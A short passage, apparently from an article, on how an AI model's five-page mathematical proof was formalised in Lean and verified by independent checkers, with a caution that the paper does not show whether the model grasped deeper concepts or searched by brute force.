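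Five pages is also enough only for a reader who already knows the field. The formal version has 3,753 lines in the proof language Lean and relies on a large library of existing mathematics. Go Check Yourself traced everything the proof depends on and counted 55,855 definitions, theorems and other items. Three independent checkers accepted the proof. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has since written a step-by-step explanation of the construction.

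The paper describes a transformation but not how the model represented the problem while looking for one, so it isn't evidence that the model has finer or deeper concepts than mathematicians do. A model that tried a huge number of constructions could have produced the same five pages as one that noticed a new structure.
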